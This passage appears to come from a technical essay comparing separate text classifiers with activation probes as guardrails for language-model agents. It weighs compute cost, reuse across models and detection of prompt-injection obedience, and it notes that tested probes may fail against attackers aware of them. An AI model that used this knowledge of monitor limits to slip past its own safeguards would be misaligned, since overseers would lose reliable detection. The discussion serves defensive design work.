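A text classifier avoids the problem of moving a probe, because its score depends only on the text. Duan notes that this makes text-based guardrails easier to reuse across models. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues relied on this when they compared older text classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 with newer ones guarding Claude Opus 4. They didn't think the difference in models affected the comparison much, because earlier work had found that the whole system's robustness depended mainly on the classifiers.

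A text classifier's threshold may still need to change when the model does. A new agent may open longer files or call different tools, so the classifier would receive different text even if users' requests stayed the same.

The main disadvantage of a separate text classifier is the cost of running it. Anthropic's first generation of text classifiers added about 23% to the computation required, but a fair comparison would use a much smaller classifier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that their better probes performed about as well as separate classifiers that used 2% to 9% as much computation as the guarded model. The attacks in that test came from people who were attacking other Claude models and didn't know about the probes, so the result may not hold against someone who does. If it does hold, a probe saves a few percent of running costs. That is a lot of money for Google or Anthropic,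 but a small company might spend more on moving and testing the probe than it would save.

A text classifier also can't detect whether a particular agent is about to obey an injection. A monitor can detect this only from the agent's activations, or later from its reasoning or actions.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that probes and text classifiers pick up partly different signals, and that combining them gave better protection than either alone. An operator could launch a new model with only the text classifier, then add the probe once it had passed its tests on that model.
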